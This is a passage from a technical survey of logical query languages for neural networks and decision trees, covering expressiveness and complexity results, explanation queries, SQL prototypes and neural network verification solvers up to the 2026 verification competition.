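A quantifier over real numbers now becomes a quantifier over cells. The condition F(x) = y ∧ y > 1/2 is true on three cells: the piece of y = x above the interval from 1/2 to 1, the point (1, 1), and the half-line y = 1 to the right of it. To evaluate ∃y, the formula replaces each of these cells with the part of the x-axis below it, which gives the interval from 1/2 to 1, the point 1, and the half-line beyond it. Since at least one cell remains, the sentence ∃x ∃y (F(x) = y ∧ y > 1/2) is true. The formula treats "for all" as "not exists not", as before. For a query with free variables, evaluation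 stops when only those variables remain and returns the cells that make up the answer.

To find the pieces when there are several hidden layers, the proof constructs a piecewise linear function for every neuron, one layer at a time. It combines the boundaries from all the incoming functions, adds the functions on each resulting region, and draws a new boundary wherever the sum is 0, because ReLU bends the function there. The tuples that describe one layer's regions are built from the previous layer's tuples, so they get longer with every layer. A single formula has a fixed number of variables, so the depth has to be fixed.

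Because each neuron gets its own function, the method also handles queries that FO(R, F) can't express about the network as a whole. One example is finding the inputs that activate a given neuron most strongly, a common technique for interpreting image classifiers.

| Query | FO(R, F) | FO(SUM), for a fixed depth and number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | no | yes |
| Neurons that can be removed | no | yes |
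| Robustness or nearest counterfactual, in the max norm | yes | yes |
| Slope at a given point | yes | yes |
| Integral | no | yes |
| SHAP score, with independent uniform features | no | yes |

In a November 2024 talk, Grohe and colleagues listed the slope as an example of a nonlinear query that FO(SUM) can express. At a fixed depth, FO(SUM) can therefore express every query in the linear part of FO(R, F) and some nonlinear ones. It is reasonable to require a query language for networks to match at least FO(R, F), but two languages that both do so may still differ in expressive power.

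### What the translation costs

The proof gives a formula for every linear query, but there can be much easier ways to answer the query. Monotonicity for a network with one input needs four variables, two for the inputs and two for their outputs. If the function has 100 pieces, the construction starts with 300 hyperplanes that involve the last variable, since it pairs each piece with each of the three earlier variables. These hyperplanes have up to 44,850 pairwise intersections. Intersecting those in pairs can give about a billion more, and repeating the step can give about 5 · 10¹⁷. A much shorter FO(SUM) formula calculates the slopes of the 100 pieces and checks that none is negative.

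Grohe and colleagues expect the translated queries to be very complex and see them as a challenge for database systems. They suggest that a system could compute a network's cell decomposition once and store it as an index for later queries.

The translation does establish an upper bound on the computation. Grohe shows that evaluating a fixed FO(SUM) formula is in uniform TC⁰, one of the lowest classes in complexity theory. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of polynomial size with a fixed number of layers can solve it. The circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1, as well as "and", "or" and "not" gates. "Uniform" means that a simple rule generates the circuit for each input length. Such circuits can add long lists of numbers, multiply and divide, which covers all the arithmetic in FO(SUM). Every problem in uniform TC⁰ also has a polynomial-time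 algorithm.

For a fixed depth and number of inputs, the query ∃x ¬ F(x) = 0 is therefore in TC⁰. Without the limit on depth, it is NP-hard even for one input. Grohe finds the low complexity remarkable because the query resembles the satisfiability problem for Boolean circuits, which is already hard at depth 3. However, the satisfiability problem doesn't fix the number of inputs, as this result does. For 784 inputs, the exponent in the polynomial is again too large for the result to be of much practical use.

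*Neuro-Relational Programs*, a June 2026 paper on programs that combine database rules with neural computation, uses a related logic to describe which queries these programs can compute. The logic is first-order with real-valued counting, and the paper proves it equivalent, on ordered structures without weights, to an older counting logic that captures uniform TC⁰.

### Networks of unknown depth

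Grohe and colleagues proved that any FO(SUM) sentence that is model-agnostic on all networks with a given number of inputs, whatever their depth, is either true of all of them or false of all of them. So no single FO(SUM) sentence can express even F(0) = 0 for networks of every depth.

To see why, suppose that a model-agnostic sentence φ is true of a network A and false of a network B, each with one input. We build a larger network with two long chains of units that run side by side from the input to the output and pass their values along unchanged. (A ReLU unit cannot output a negative number, so each link needs two units, computing ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), whose difference is z. The published proof uses one unit per link, which loses negative values.) We put A in the middle of the first chain and B in the middle of the second. The first chain connects to the output with weight 1, and the second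 with weight 0.

The large network computes the same function as A, so φ is true of it. If A and B swap places, the network computes the same function as B, so φ is false of it. But FO(SUM) is local, meaning that for each sentence there is a radius r such that the sentence's truth value depends only on how many units have each kind of surroundings within r connections. If the chains are long enough, nothing within r connections of A or B shows which chain A or B is in. The two large networks then have the same surroundings in the same numbers, so φ has the same truth value on both. This contradiction shows that A and B cannot exist.

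Grohe and colleagues compare depth to a database schema, the list of tables and columns that one has to know before writing an SQL query. Someone who queries a single network can look up its depth and choose the matching formula, so the theorem is only a minor obstacle. It is a bigger obstacle to a use they also have in mind, searching a collection of old models for those that behave in a certain way, because the models may have different depths.

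### Adding recursion

Evaluating a network of any depth requires repeating the same step until every layer has a value. In January 2026, Grohe and colleagues added this ability to FO(SUM) and called the result IFP(SUM). A recursive rule defines a function on the units, which starts out undefined everywhere. The following rule evaluates a network with one input:

```
eval(u)  ←  if u = in then val
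            else if u = out then b(u) + Σ(v : E(v, u)) w(v, u) · eval(v)
            else ReLU(b(u) + Σ(v : E(v, u)) w(v, u) · eval(v))
```

In each round, the rule calculates values for units that do not have them yet. A sum with an undefined term is undefined, so a unit gets a value only after all units that feed into it have values. On the example network with val = 1/2, the evaluation takes three rounds.

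| After round | in | h₁ | h₂ | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 1 | 1/2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | ⊥ |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The definition of ReLU needs a small adjustment for this to work. In these logics ⊥ counts as smaller than every number, so "if t > 0 then t else 0" would turn an undefined sum into 0, and the hidden units would keep that value permanently. Grohe replaces the final 0 with 0 · t, which is undefined whenever t is.

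Since values never change once defined, the process always stops. Some algorithms, such as the standard method for finding all shortest paths in a graph, are easier to write if later rounds can overwrite earlier values. Grohe and colleagues prove that allowing overwriting adds no expressive power, because a rule can store a separate value for each round.

Recursion can produce enormous numbers. Suppose the first unit of a chain has the value 2 and each later unit has the square of the value before it. After 40 steps, the value is 2 to the power 2⁴⁰, which has more than a trillion binary digits. The scalar fragment of IFP(SUM) prevents this by forbidding multiplication of two recursively defined values and division by such a value. The fragment can still evaluate networks, because evaluation multiplies recursive values only by weights. Grohe and colleagues prove that every fixed query in the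 scalar fragment takes polynomial time.

The converse is only partly true. A polynomial-time algorithm can run a network on the input 1 and check whether the output is an even whole number, but no IFP(SUM) formula expresses this, even for networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. Such a network can produce a large number by adding the outputs of many interchangeable neurons. The language has no variables for numbers, and recursion can't go through interchangeable neurons one by one, because every rule applies to all of them in the same way.

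The scalar fragment does express every polynomial-time model-agnostic query if merging interchangeable neurons leaves a network whose weights are fractions with numerators and denominators at most polynomial in its number of units. Merging is necessary because a thousand parallel neurons with connections of weight 1 can have the same effect as a single connection of weight 1,000.

### Can recursion replace the limit on depth?

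Grohe and colleagues conjecture that recursion is not enough to translate every linear query for networks of all depths: for any number of inputs, some yes-or-no query in the linear fragment has no equivalent in IFP(SUM). They prove this for the scalar fragment of IFP(SUM) if P ≠ NP, because ∃x ¬ F(x) = 0 is NP-hard and the scalar fragment expresses only polynomial-time queries. The argument does not carry over to full IFP(SUM), where just writing down a value can take exponential time.

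The tent map shows why the proof for fixed depth fails when depth can grow. Applied k times, the map has 2^k pieces, but a network with only 2k hidden neurons can compute it. An IFP(SUM) formula describes objects by tuples of a fixed length, and the number of such tuples is only polynomial in k, so for large k there are too few to give each piece its own label. This rules out translations that label every piece, but it does not prove the conjecture, since another formula might answer the query without listing the pieces.

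A more powerful kind of recursion avoids the shortage of labels. An iterated transduction repeatedly replaces the whole structure with a new one defined by FO(SUM) formulas, and the new structure can have more elements than the old. Each round can therefore turn the regions for one layer into new elements for the next round to use. Grohe and colleagues can translate every linear yes-or-no query for a fixed number of inputs this way, whatever the network's depth, with a number of rounds proportional to the depth. They call it a "nuclear option" because iterated transductions without a limit on the number of rounds can carry out any computation on structures with rational weights. Given that power, it is unsurprising that they can express all these linear queries.

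*Logical Aspects of Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Steegmans (2026), defines a variant that also creates new elements but always terminates, and shows that this variant is enough to repeat the proof without a limit on depth.

Grohe's 2026 overview leaves two questions open, and neither appears to have been settled since. The first is whether one can prove, without assuming P ≠ NP, that ∃x ¬ F(x) = 0 is inexpressible in IFP(SUM), or even in its scalar fragment. A proof for full IFP(SUM) would confirm the conjecture. The second is whether the translation for fixed depth extends from the linear fragment to all of FO(R, F).

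The extension is difficult partly because nonlinear cells can have irrational corners. If a network's weights are rational, an FO(SUM) term can calculate only rational numbers from them, because the language has only the four basic arithmetic operations. A term can calculate where two lines meet, but not a cell corner at √2. A proof would have to describe such numbers indirectly, as Collins's algorithm does with a polynomial and an interval. Multiplication doesn't always cause this difficulty. In the slope query, for example, the slope of a piece is a fraction calculated from the weights.

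### A prototype in SQL

Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2025), in *SQL4NN*, tested how much of this an ordinary database can do. They stored networks in two tables. One had a row for each unit and its bias, and the other had a row for each connection and its weight. A third table held the inputs. They ran all queries in one database system, DuckDB, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

They ran the evaluation on a standard network for recognising handwritten digits, trained on the MNIST images, and on several variants of different sizes. The original network is convolutional, and they converted it into a plain graph of units and connections. SQL queries classified digits that users drew by hand, read handwritten zip codes and compared the variants, all fast enough for interactive use.

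They also timed evaluation on larger networks, starting from one with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 10,000 units each. In the paper's graphs, the time grew linearly with the number of inputs, the number of input vectors and the depth. It grew with the square of the layer size, as one would expect, because two neighbouring layers of 10,000 units have 100 million connections between them. On a network of depth 5, a recursive query, which can be written without knowing the depth, was faster than a fixed sequence of five queries, one per layer.

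Their verification example was a network with one input and one hidden layer, trained to approximate a sine wave. SQL queries calculated its breakpoints and slopes from the weights, and another query added up the areas to get the integral. The audience could check the result because the integral of sine over a full period is 0. Queries on the same tables can also check whether the output ever exceeds a limit, such as a top speed. The example network's function is flat before the first breakpoint and after the last, and its highest breakpoint has height 1, so no output exceeds 1.

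This is a small part of what the theorem guarantees. It covers questions about all real inputs, but only for the simplest networks, and it uses handwritten queries for piecewise linear functions of one variable. The general translation, which uses cells in higher dimensions, would be much harder to run.

Gerarts and colleagues also tried queries about the network's structure. One query finds units whose incoming weights are all close to zero, as candidates for pruning. Users could adjust the threshold with a slider. The original digit network had a few such units, and the smaller versions had fewer. The query does not include biases, but a unit with tiny incoming weights and a large positive bias still sends a nearly constant signal to the next layer. Deleting that unit can change the output unless one adjusts the next layer's biases.

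The most demanding query measured each pixel's influence by setting that pixel to zero and comparing the outputs. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, this means evaluating the network on 784 altered images and the original. Doing this in a single SQL query took too long for interactive use, so Gerarts and colleagues used a Python program to run the 784 evaluations as separate SQL queries, several at a time. A follow-up project at UHasselt, *Models are data too*, runs until January 2030 and is to implement queries for pruning, interpretability and formal verification.

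## Query languages for models with yes-or-no features

Each formula of FO(R, F) applies only to networks with a fixed number of inputs. In a second family of query languages, one formula works for any number of features, but every feature must be a yes-or-no question. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first of these languages, FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). Like FO(R, F), FOIL is a first-order logic that can refer to a model only through its outputs, so it provides a second test of how well such a logic suits interpretability.

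### Partial inputs as objects

A Boolean model with n features classifies every tuple of n zeros and ones as positive or negative. The variables of FOIL stand for partial instances, which are tuples whose entries are 0, 1 or ⊥ ("undefined"). A single variable therefore covers all of an applicant's features, however many there are. The language has two predicates:

- Pos(x) is true if x has no undefined entries and the model classifies it as positive;
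- x ⊆ y is true if y agrees with x wherever x is defined.

For example, (1, 0, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 0, 1) is true, but (1, 0, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 1, 1) is false. The formula Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y) defines the instances with no undefined entries. The completions of a partial instance are the full instances that contain it.

Suppose a bank accepts applicants who own a house, and also those who have both a stable job and a clean credit record. With the features in that order, the rule is x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). A sufficient reason for a decision is a part of the input that guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. In FOIL, y is a sufficient reason for x if

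SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))).

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the partial instance (1, ⊥, ⊥) is a sufficient reason, because the bank accepts everyone who owns a house. The job alone, (⊥, 1, ⊥), is not, because the bank rejects (0, 1, 0). Five of the eight partial instances contained in (1, 1, 1) are sufficient reasons, including (1, 1, 1) itself. A minimal sufficient reason contains no smaller one:

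MSR(x, y) = SR(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊆ y ∧ SR(x, z) → z = y).

This leaves (1, ⊥, ⊥) and (⊥, 1, 1).

A formula has to work for any number of features, so it cannot name a particular one, and the user supplies the feature as a parameter instead. To test whether house ownership alone ever changes a decision, the user passes (⊥, 0, 0) and (⊥, 1, 1), which mark the other two features to hold constant. A fixed formula is then true if two applicants agree on those features but receive different decisions, as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0) do here.

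### Minimal is not minimum

A minimum sufficient reason is a sufficient reason with the fewest defined features. Owning a house uses one feature, while having a job and a clean record uses two, so only (1, ⊥, ⊥) qualifies. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proves that no FOIL formula defines minimum sufficient reasons, even if the models are decision trees.

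Their proof uses larger versions of the bank's rule. A model accepts an input if the first n features are all 1 or the last p are. The all-ones input then has two minimal sufficient reasons, the first block and the second. If n = p, both are minimum, but if p = n + 1, only the first is. The spoiler–duplicator game shows that no formula with q nested quantifiers can distinguish these cases once both blocks have at least 3^q features. For a similar reason, FO(R, F) cannot compare the sizes of two finite sets, but it can compare numbers of features by adding up one variable per feature.

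FOIL cannot express SHAP scores either. Arenas and colleagues noted in 2021 that the language would need a way to count positive completions and to go through all sets of features.

### The cost of an explanation

Three features have only 27 partial instances, but 100 features have about 5 · 10⁴⁷, so an algorithm has to work from the model's description. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) determined the computational complexity of several explanation tasks for three kinds of models. Two of these are perceptrons, which give a positive answer if a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold, and ReLU networks with a threshold at the output.

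| Task | Decision trees | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this partial instance a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | complete for level 2 |
| How many completions are positive? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

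A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers have short certificates, and here the certificate is a completion with a different decision. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. Level 2 refers to the polynomial hierarchy, and the two levels correspond to "some" and "every" in the task, which asks for some set of features that fixes the decision under every possible completion.

Perceptrons avoid this difficulty because each feature's effect is independent of the others. The bank's rule is equivalent to 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. At (1, 1, 1) the sum is 4, so it can fall by 2 without changing the decision. Letting the house (x₁) vary can lower the sum by 2, and letting either the job or the credit record vary can lower it by 1. If we start with the features that have the smallest effect, we can let both the job and the credit record vary, which leaves the house as the minimum reason.

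Barceló and colleagues proposed the computational complexity of these tasks as a formal measure of how interpretable a class of models is. By this measure, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all of the tasks. Perceptrons are more interpretable than neural networks on most of them, and the comparison between perceptrons and trees depends on the task. Barceló and colleagues did not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, and an explanation that is easy to compute can still be unreadable. The results show that the same short formula can be easy to evaluate on one kind of model and hard on another. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) lists similar hardness results for ensembles of trees.

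Evaluating FOIL queries can be hard even on decision trees. In 2021, Arenas and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a partial instance can be completed to a positive one whose classification stays the same when any single feature is changed. Existential queries on trees take polynomial time, but they cannot express that an instance is full. The 2023 paper proved that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some fixed FOIL query on decision trees is hard for that level.

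The 2021 prototype was nevertheless fast on the queries it supported. It evaluated 60 random existential and universal queries on 24 trees with up to 350 features and 1,000 leaves. Queries took about 0.2 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds on a computer with 2 GB of memory.

### Quantifying over the nodes of a tree

DT-FOIL, the 2023 language for decision trees, no longer treats the model as a black box. Its main quantifiers range over the tree's nodes and leaves, which are far fewer than the partial instances. Each leaf corresponds to a partial instance that records the answers on the path to it. If a tree for the bank's rule tests the house first, then the job and then the credit record, its accepting leaves are (1, ⊥, ⊥) and (0, 1, 1), and its rejecting leaves are (0, 0, ⊥) and (0, 1, 0).

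To check that (⊥, 1, 1) guarantees acceptance, we need to look only at the leaves that do not contradict it. These are (1, ⊥, ⊥) and (0, 1, 1), and both accept. This is why every fixed DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time. DT-FOIL also has a predicate that compares how many features two partial instances define. But it cannot define minimum sufficient reasons unless P = NP, because checking whether a given reason is minimum is coNP-complete on trees.

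Arenas and colleagues therefore added two extensions. Q-DT-FOIL allows quantifiers over all partial instances, as long as "for all" and "there exists" do not alternate. OPT-DT-FOIL has an operator min[φ, ρ], which returns an object that satisfies φ and is minimal in the order ρ. Among sufficient reasons, ordering by containment gives a minimal one, and ordering by the number of defined features gives a minimum one.

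The search uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a propositional formula. SAT solvers are often fast, although the problem is NP-complete. The encoding has one variable for each combination of a feature of the unknown partial instance and a possible value, which is 0, 1 or ⊥ (undefined). Other variables record which nodes of the tree the instance's completions can reach. If a reachable node tests an undefined feature, both of its branches are reachable. To require that all completions are positive, the encoding requires every reachable leaf to be positive.

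To find a minimal sufficient reason, the program uses the solver to find any sufficient reason, then repeatedly searches for a smaller one until none exists. For (1, 1, 1), the solver might return (1, 1, 1), then (⊥, 1, 1), then (1, ⊥, ⊥), and then report that nothing smaller exists. With containment as the order, the search could stop at (⊥, 1, 1), because it does not contain (1, ⊥, ⊥).

In the experiments, queries took on the order of seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. Most of these trees were trained on random data, which allowed their size to be varied freely. On trees with 500 leaves that classified black-and-white images of digits, one query showed that adding a single white pixel to an image of a 3 changed its classification, and another showed that inverting every pixel of an 8 did not. The program can run every query in the paper but not every query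 in the language, because the general polynomial-time algorithm for comparing partial instances has a constant factor too large for practical use.

### ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues extended this approach beyond trees in *EXPLAINER* (July 2026). They judge FOIL unsuitable as a practical query language because it cannot express minimum explanations and the complexity of its queries reaches every level of the polynomial hierarchy. Their language, ExplAIner, adds a way to compare sizes and limits complexity by building formulas in three layers.

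*Comparisons of partial instances.* The lowest layer contains all first-order formulas about containment and size that do not mention the model. Evaluating them takes polynomial time because their truth depends only on how many features have each combination of values. For x = (1, 1, 1) and y = (1, ⊥, ⊥), one feature has the combination (1, 1) and two have (1, ⊥). A formula about partial instances becomes a formula about these counts in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but without multiplication. Like the theory of the real numbers, this theory has a quantifier elimination procedure, so evaluating a fixed query only requires checking a fixed set of conditions on the counts.

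The middle layer adds two predicates. AllPos is true of a partial instance if all its completions are positive, and AllNeg is true if they are all negative. The layer allows "there exists" over all partial instances, but "for all" only over those with one defined feature, of which there are 2n for a model with n features. If AllPos and AllNeg can be evaluated in polynomial time, every query in this layer is in NP, so a SAT solver can answer it.

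The top layer combines such searches with "and", "or" and "not". For example, y is a minimum sufficient reason for x if y is a sufficient reason and a search for a smaller one finds none. A fixed query needs a fixed number of solver calls, however large the model is.

These bounds concern checking a given explanation. Finding one can be harder, because the search adds another "there exists" in front of conditions that may already contain "for all". Arenas and colleagues prove that for some ExplAIner queries, a polynomial number of solver calls is not enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Opt-FOIL avoids this by allowing only formulas from the middle layer inside its min operator. Its evaluation algorithm finds a first answer by settling one feature at a time, with at most two solver calls per feature, and then looks for smaller answers as before. There are 3^n partial instances,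 but every order that the lowest layer can define has only chains of polynomial length, so the search ends after polynomially many steps.

AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time for decision trees and for some Boolean circuits, such as those in which the inputs of each "or" are never true together and the inputs of each "and" share no features. An algorithm can count the positive completions of such a circuit by adding at each "or" and multiplying at each "and", adjusting for features that a branch does not mention. The case for ExplAIner relies on proofs of these time bounds, while the measured running times come from the earlier implementation for trees.

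The guarantees do not extend to neural networks. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so AllPos and AllNeg cannot both take polynomial time unless P = NP. ExplAIner can express the same queries about a network, but a fixed number of ordinary SAT calls may no longer be enough to answer them.

### The same explanations over the real numbers

The network F(x) = f(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), where f is the ramp of the example network, computes the bank's rule on yes-or-no inputs. If we choose the fixed features in advance, a sufficient reason is a universal query. That owning a house guarantees acceptance becomes

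∀y₂ ∀y₃ (0 ≤ y₂ ∧ y₂ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ y₃ ∧ y₃ ≤ 1 → F(1, y₂, y₃) ≥ 0.9).

The formula is true because the input to f is at least 1. It is stronger than its Boolean counterpart because it covers all values between 0 and 1. For example, a network that computes |2y − 1| outputs 1 for both y = 0 and y = 1, but 0 for y = 1/2. Without the bounds on y₂ and y₃, even the formula for the bank would be false, since large negative values lower the output to 0.

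If the set of fixed features is itself unknown, writing out each choice takes one disjunct per set, about 10³⁰ for a hundred features. As before, variables sᵢ that are 1 for fixed features and 0 for the others avoid this list. Let Suff(s) abbreviate the condition that s consists of zeros and ones and fixes enough features to guarantee acceptance. The minimum sufficient reasons then satisfy

Suff(s) ∧ ∀t (Suff(t) → s₁ + … + s_m ≤ t₁ + … + t_m).

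On the bank's network with a = (1, 1, 1), the answer is s = (1, 0, 0). FO(R, F) can therefore express a query that FOIL cannot, but each number of features needs a new formula.

FO(R, F) has a clearer advantage on numeric features. The 2021 prototype splits each numeric feature's range at the thresholds that occur in the tree and the query. If a tree tests whether age is at most 16 or at most 24, and the query mentions 18, four yes-or-no features record which interval contains the age. This loses nothing on a tree, because each test compares one feature with a constant. But a ReLU network can accept applicants when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and no finite set of thresholds on x₁ and x₂ separately describes that boundary. Arenas and colleagues leave non-Boolean features in ExplAIner to future work.

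*ReasonX* (2026) expresses queries about decision trees as operations on sets of linear constraints. Numeric features therefore don't have to be converted to yes-or-no ones, and the answer to one query can be the input to another, as in constraint databases. To explain another kind of model, the user first trains a tree to imitate it, so the explanations are only as reliable as the tree's imitation of the model.

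ExplAIner measures distance by counting how many features change, which suits yes-or-no features but treats a raise of £100 and one of £15,000 alike if both cross the same threshold. The counterfactual formulas of FO(R, F) measure the size of each change. However, if any counterfactual exists over Boolean features, a nearest one does too, even with a strict inequality, because there are only finitely many inputs.

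A fixed linear query takes polynomial time on ReLU networks with a fixed depth and number of inputs. But the formula for minimum reasons gets longer with every feature, so this bound is not very informative for models with many features. When the fixed features are chosen in advance, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) treats checking whether they suffice as an ordinary verification query, which a solver for neural networks can answer. The paper speeds up such checks by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network returns a set of outputs that is certain to contain the original network's output, so a reason that suffices for the whole set also suffices for the original.

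Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes only one such check per feature. We start with all features fixed and release them one at a time, fixing a feature again if its release breaks the guarantee. For the bank's applicant, releasing the house first leads to (⊥, 1, 1), and releasing the job first leads to (1, ⊥, ⊥). Finding a minimum reason is much harder in general. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that a number of checks proportional to the number of features still suffices if the network is a sum of small networks that each take one feature. It proves that if each small network can take some constant number of features, the problem is as hard as for networks in general, and under standard assumptions no polynomial number of checks is enough in the worst case.

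## What existing solvers can check

Several programs can already answer the simplest FO(R, F) queries on trained networks, which are linear and whose quantifiers are all "for all" or all "there exists". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the standard case, a property of the form ∀x (P(x) → Q(F(x))), where P is a condition on the input, Q is one on the output, and both are usually linear. A solver negates the formula and searches for a counterexample, an input x with P(x) ∧ ¬Q(F(x)). If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on x. If it proves there is none, the property is true. It may also run out of time before doing either.

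### A robustness query in VNN-LIB

Most of these programs read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks, and the query from a second file in a language called VNN-LIB. Suppose a user wants to know whether moving the input of the example network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) by at most 1/4 from 1/2 moves the output by at most 1/5. Since f(1/2) = 1/2, the formula is

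∀x (|x − 1/2| ≤ 1/4 → |F(x) − 1/2| ≤ 1/5),

and its negation is

∃x (1/4 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 3/4 ∧ (F(x) < 3/10 ∨ F(x) > 7/10)).

In the current version, VNN-LIB 2.0, the negation becomes the following, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.25))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.75))
(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.3) (> Y[0] 0.7)))
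```

The declaration introduces the network, with X[0] for x and Y[0] for F(x). The three assertions express the three parts of the condition. The quantifier ∃x is implicit because the solver always looks for an input that satisfies all the assertions. Here the answer is "satisfiable" because, for example, X[0] = 0.75 gives an output of 0.75. If the last line had 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the answer would be "unsatisfiable", which would prove that the output moves by at most 3/10.

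For a classifier, the last assertion usually lists alternatives, one for each wrong class that might score at least as high as the right one. The files can be long because each pixel of an image needs its own lower and upper bound. Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that a file for 792 inputs and 10 classes takes a couple of thousand lines.

### Splitting on hidden units

A slightly harder query is whether the example network's output can exceed 1.2 for some input between −1 and 2. Linear programming can find the largest output for each pattern of active and inactive units. These maximums are 0, 1 and 1 for the three possible patterns, so the output cannot exceed 1.2.

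A network with n hidden units can have up to 2^n patterns, and the problem is NP-hard in general, so solvers try to avoid splitting. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It first lets a ReLU unit's output differ from the value ReLU gives for its input, solves the linear constraints, and then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Grohe and colleagues mention solvers that handle ReLU natively as a reason not to count ReLU as a disjunction in their queries.

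The first large test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden units. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some queries never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs each answered all 186 queries about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and the fastest proofs took one or two seconds.

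Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, accepts a richer query syntax than more specialised verifiers, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). One can also give each ReLU unit a variable that is 0 when the unit is inactive and 1 when it is active, then pass the problem to a general optimisation program. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for their ReLU networks and obtained all 3,755 explanations they wanted. The slowest of three kinds of explanation took 0.31 seconds on average. To avoid a strict inequality, they required a different class to win by at least 0.0001.

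### Bounds for many inputs at once

The most successful solver in the competition, α,β-CROWN, works mainly with bounds instead of exact solutions. On the interval from −1 to 2, the first hidden unit's output ReLU(x) lies below the straight line (2/3)(x + 1), which meets it at both ends. The second unit's output ReLU(x − 1) lies above the line α(x − 1) for every α between 0 and 1. Therefore

f(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1) − α(x − 1).

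The right side is affine, so its maximum on the interval is the larger of its endpoint values, 2α at x = −1 and 2 − α at x = 2. For α = 0 the bound is 2. The program improves α by gradient steps, and the best choice, α = 2/3, gives a bound of 4/3. This is still above 1.2, so the bound does not settle the query.

The program now branches on the second unit. If that unit is inactive, x is at most 1, and a new upper bound for the first unit, the line (x + 1)/2, gives f(x) ≤ 1. If it is active, x is at least 1, both units are active, and f(x) = 1. The output therefore cannot exceed 1.2 in either case. In a deeper network, a split restricts a value inside the network rather than the input directly. The β in the name stands for multipliers that include these restrictions in the bounds. The calculation consists mostly of matrix operations, so a graphics processor can handle many branches in parallel.

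Solvers can settle many queries without branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples by following gradients and then calculates bounds, but never branches. It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 46%.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen programs took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and an extended track had six more with 245. The people who proposed each benchmark set its time limits, and each program ran on a single rented machine with at most one graphics processor. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main-track queries, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT was third with 2,679.

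| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
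| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. Nearly a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 units. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are the smallest image networks in the table, with two or three layers each, but α,β-CROWN left the most queries unsettled on them. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger, but some of its queries allow only a single pixel to change.

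The share of queries a solver settles also depends on how the queries were selected. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images on which a simple bound calculation succeeds. Another benchmark oversamples hard queries about image classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of its 60. In the larger pool those queries came from, 95% of 60,000 queries finished within 1,000 seconds. However, the classifiers in that pool were trained to make proofs easier, which tends to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with pixels allowed to change by up to 8/255 of their range, the two networks classified about 57% of unmodified test images correctly, and the solver could certify about 35%.

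One benchmark, similar to the constructions in hardness proofs, turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer. Four programs settled them all. Exact answers were therefore possible at this size despite NP-hardness, although random formulas are not necessarily the hardest.

### Wrong answers

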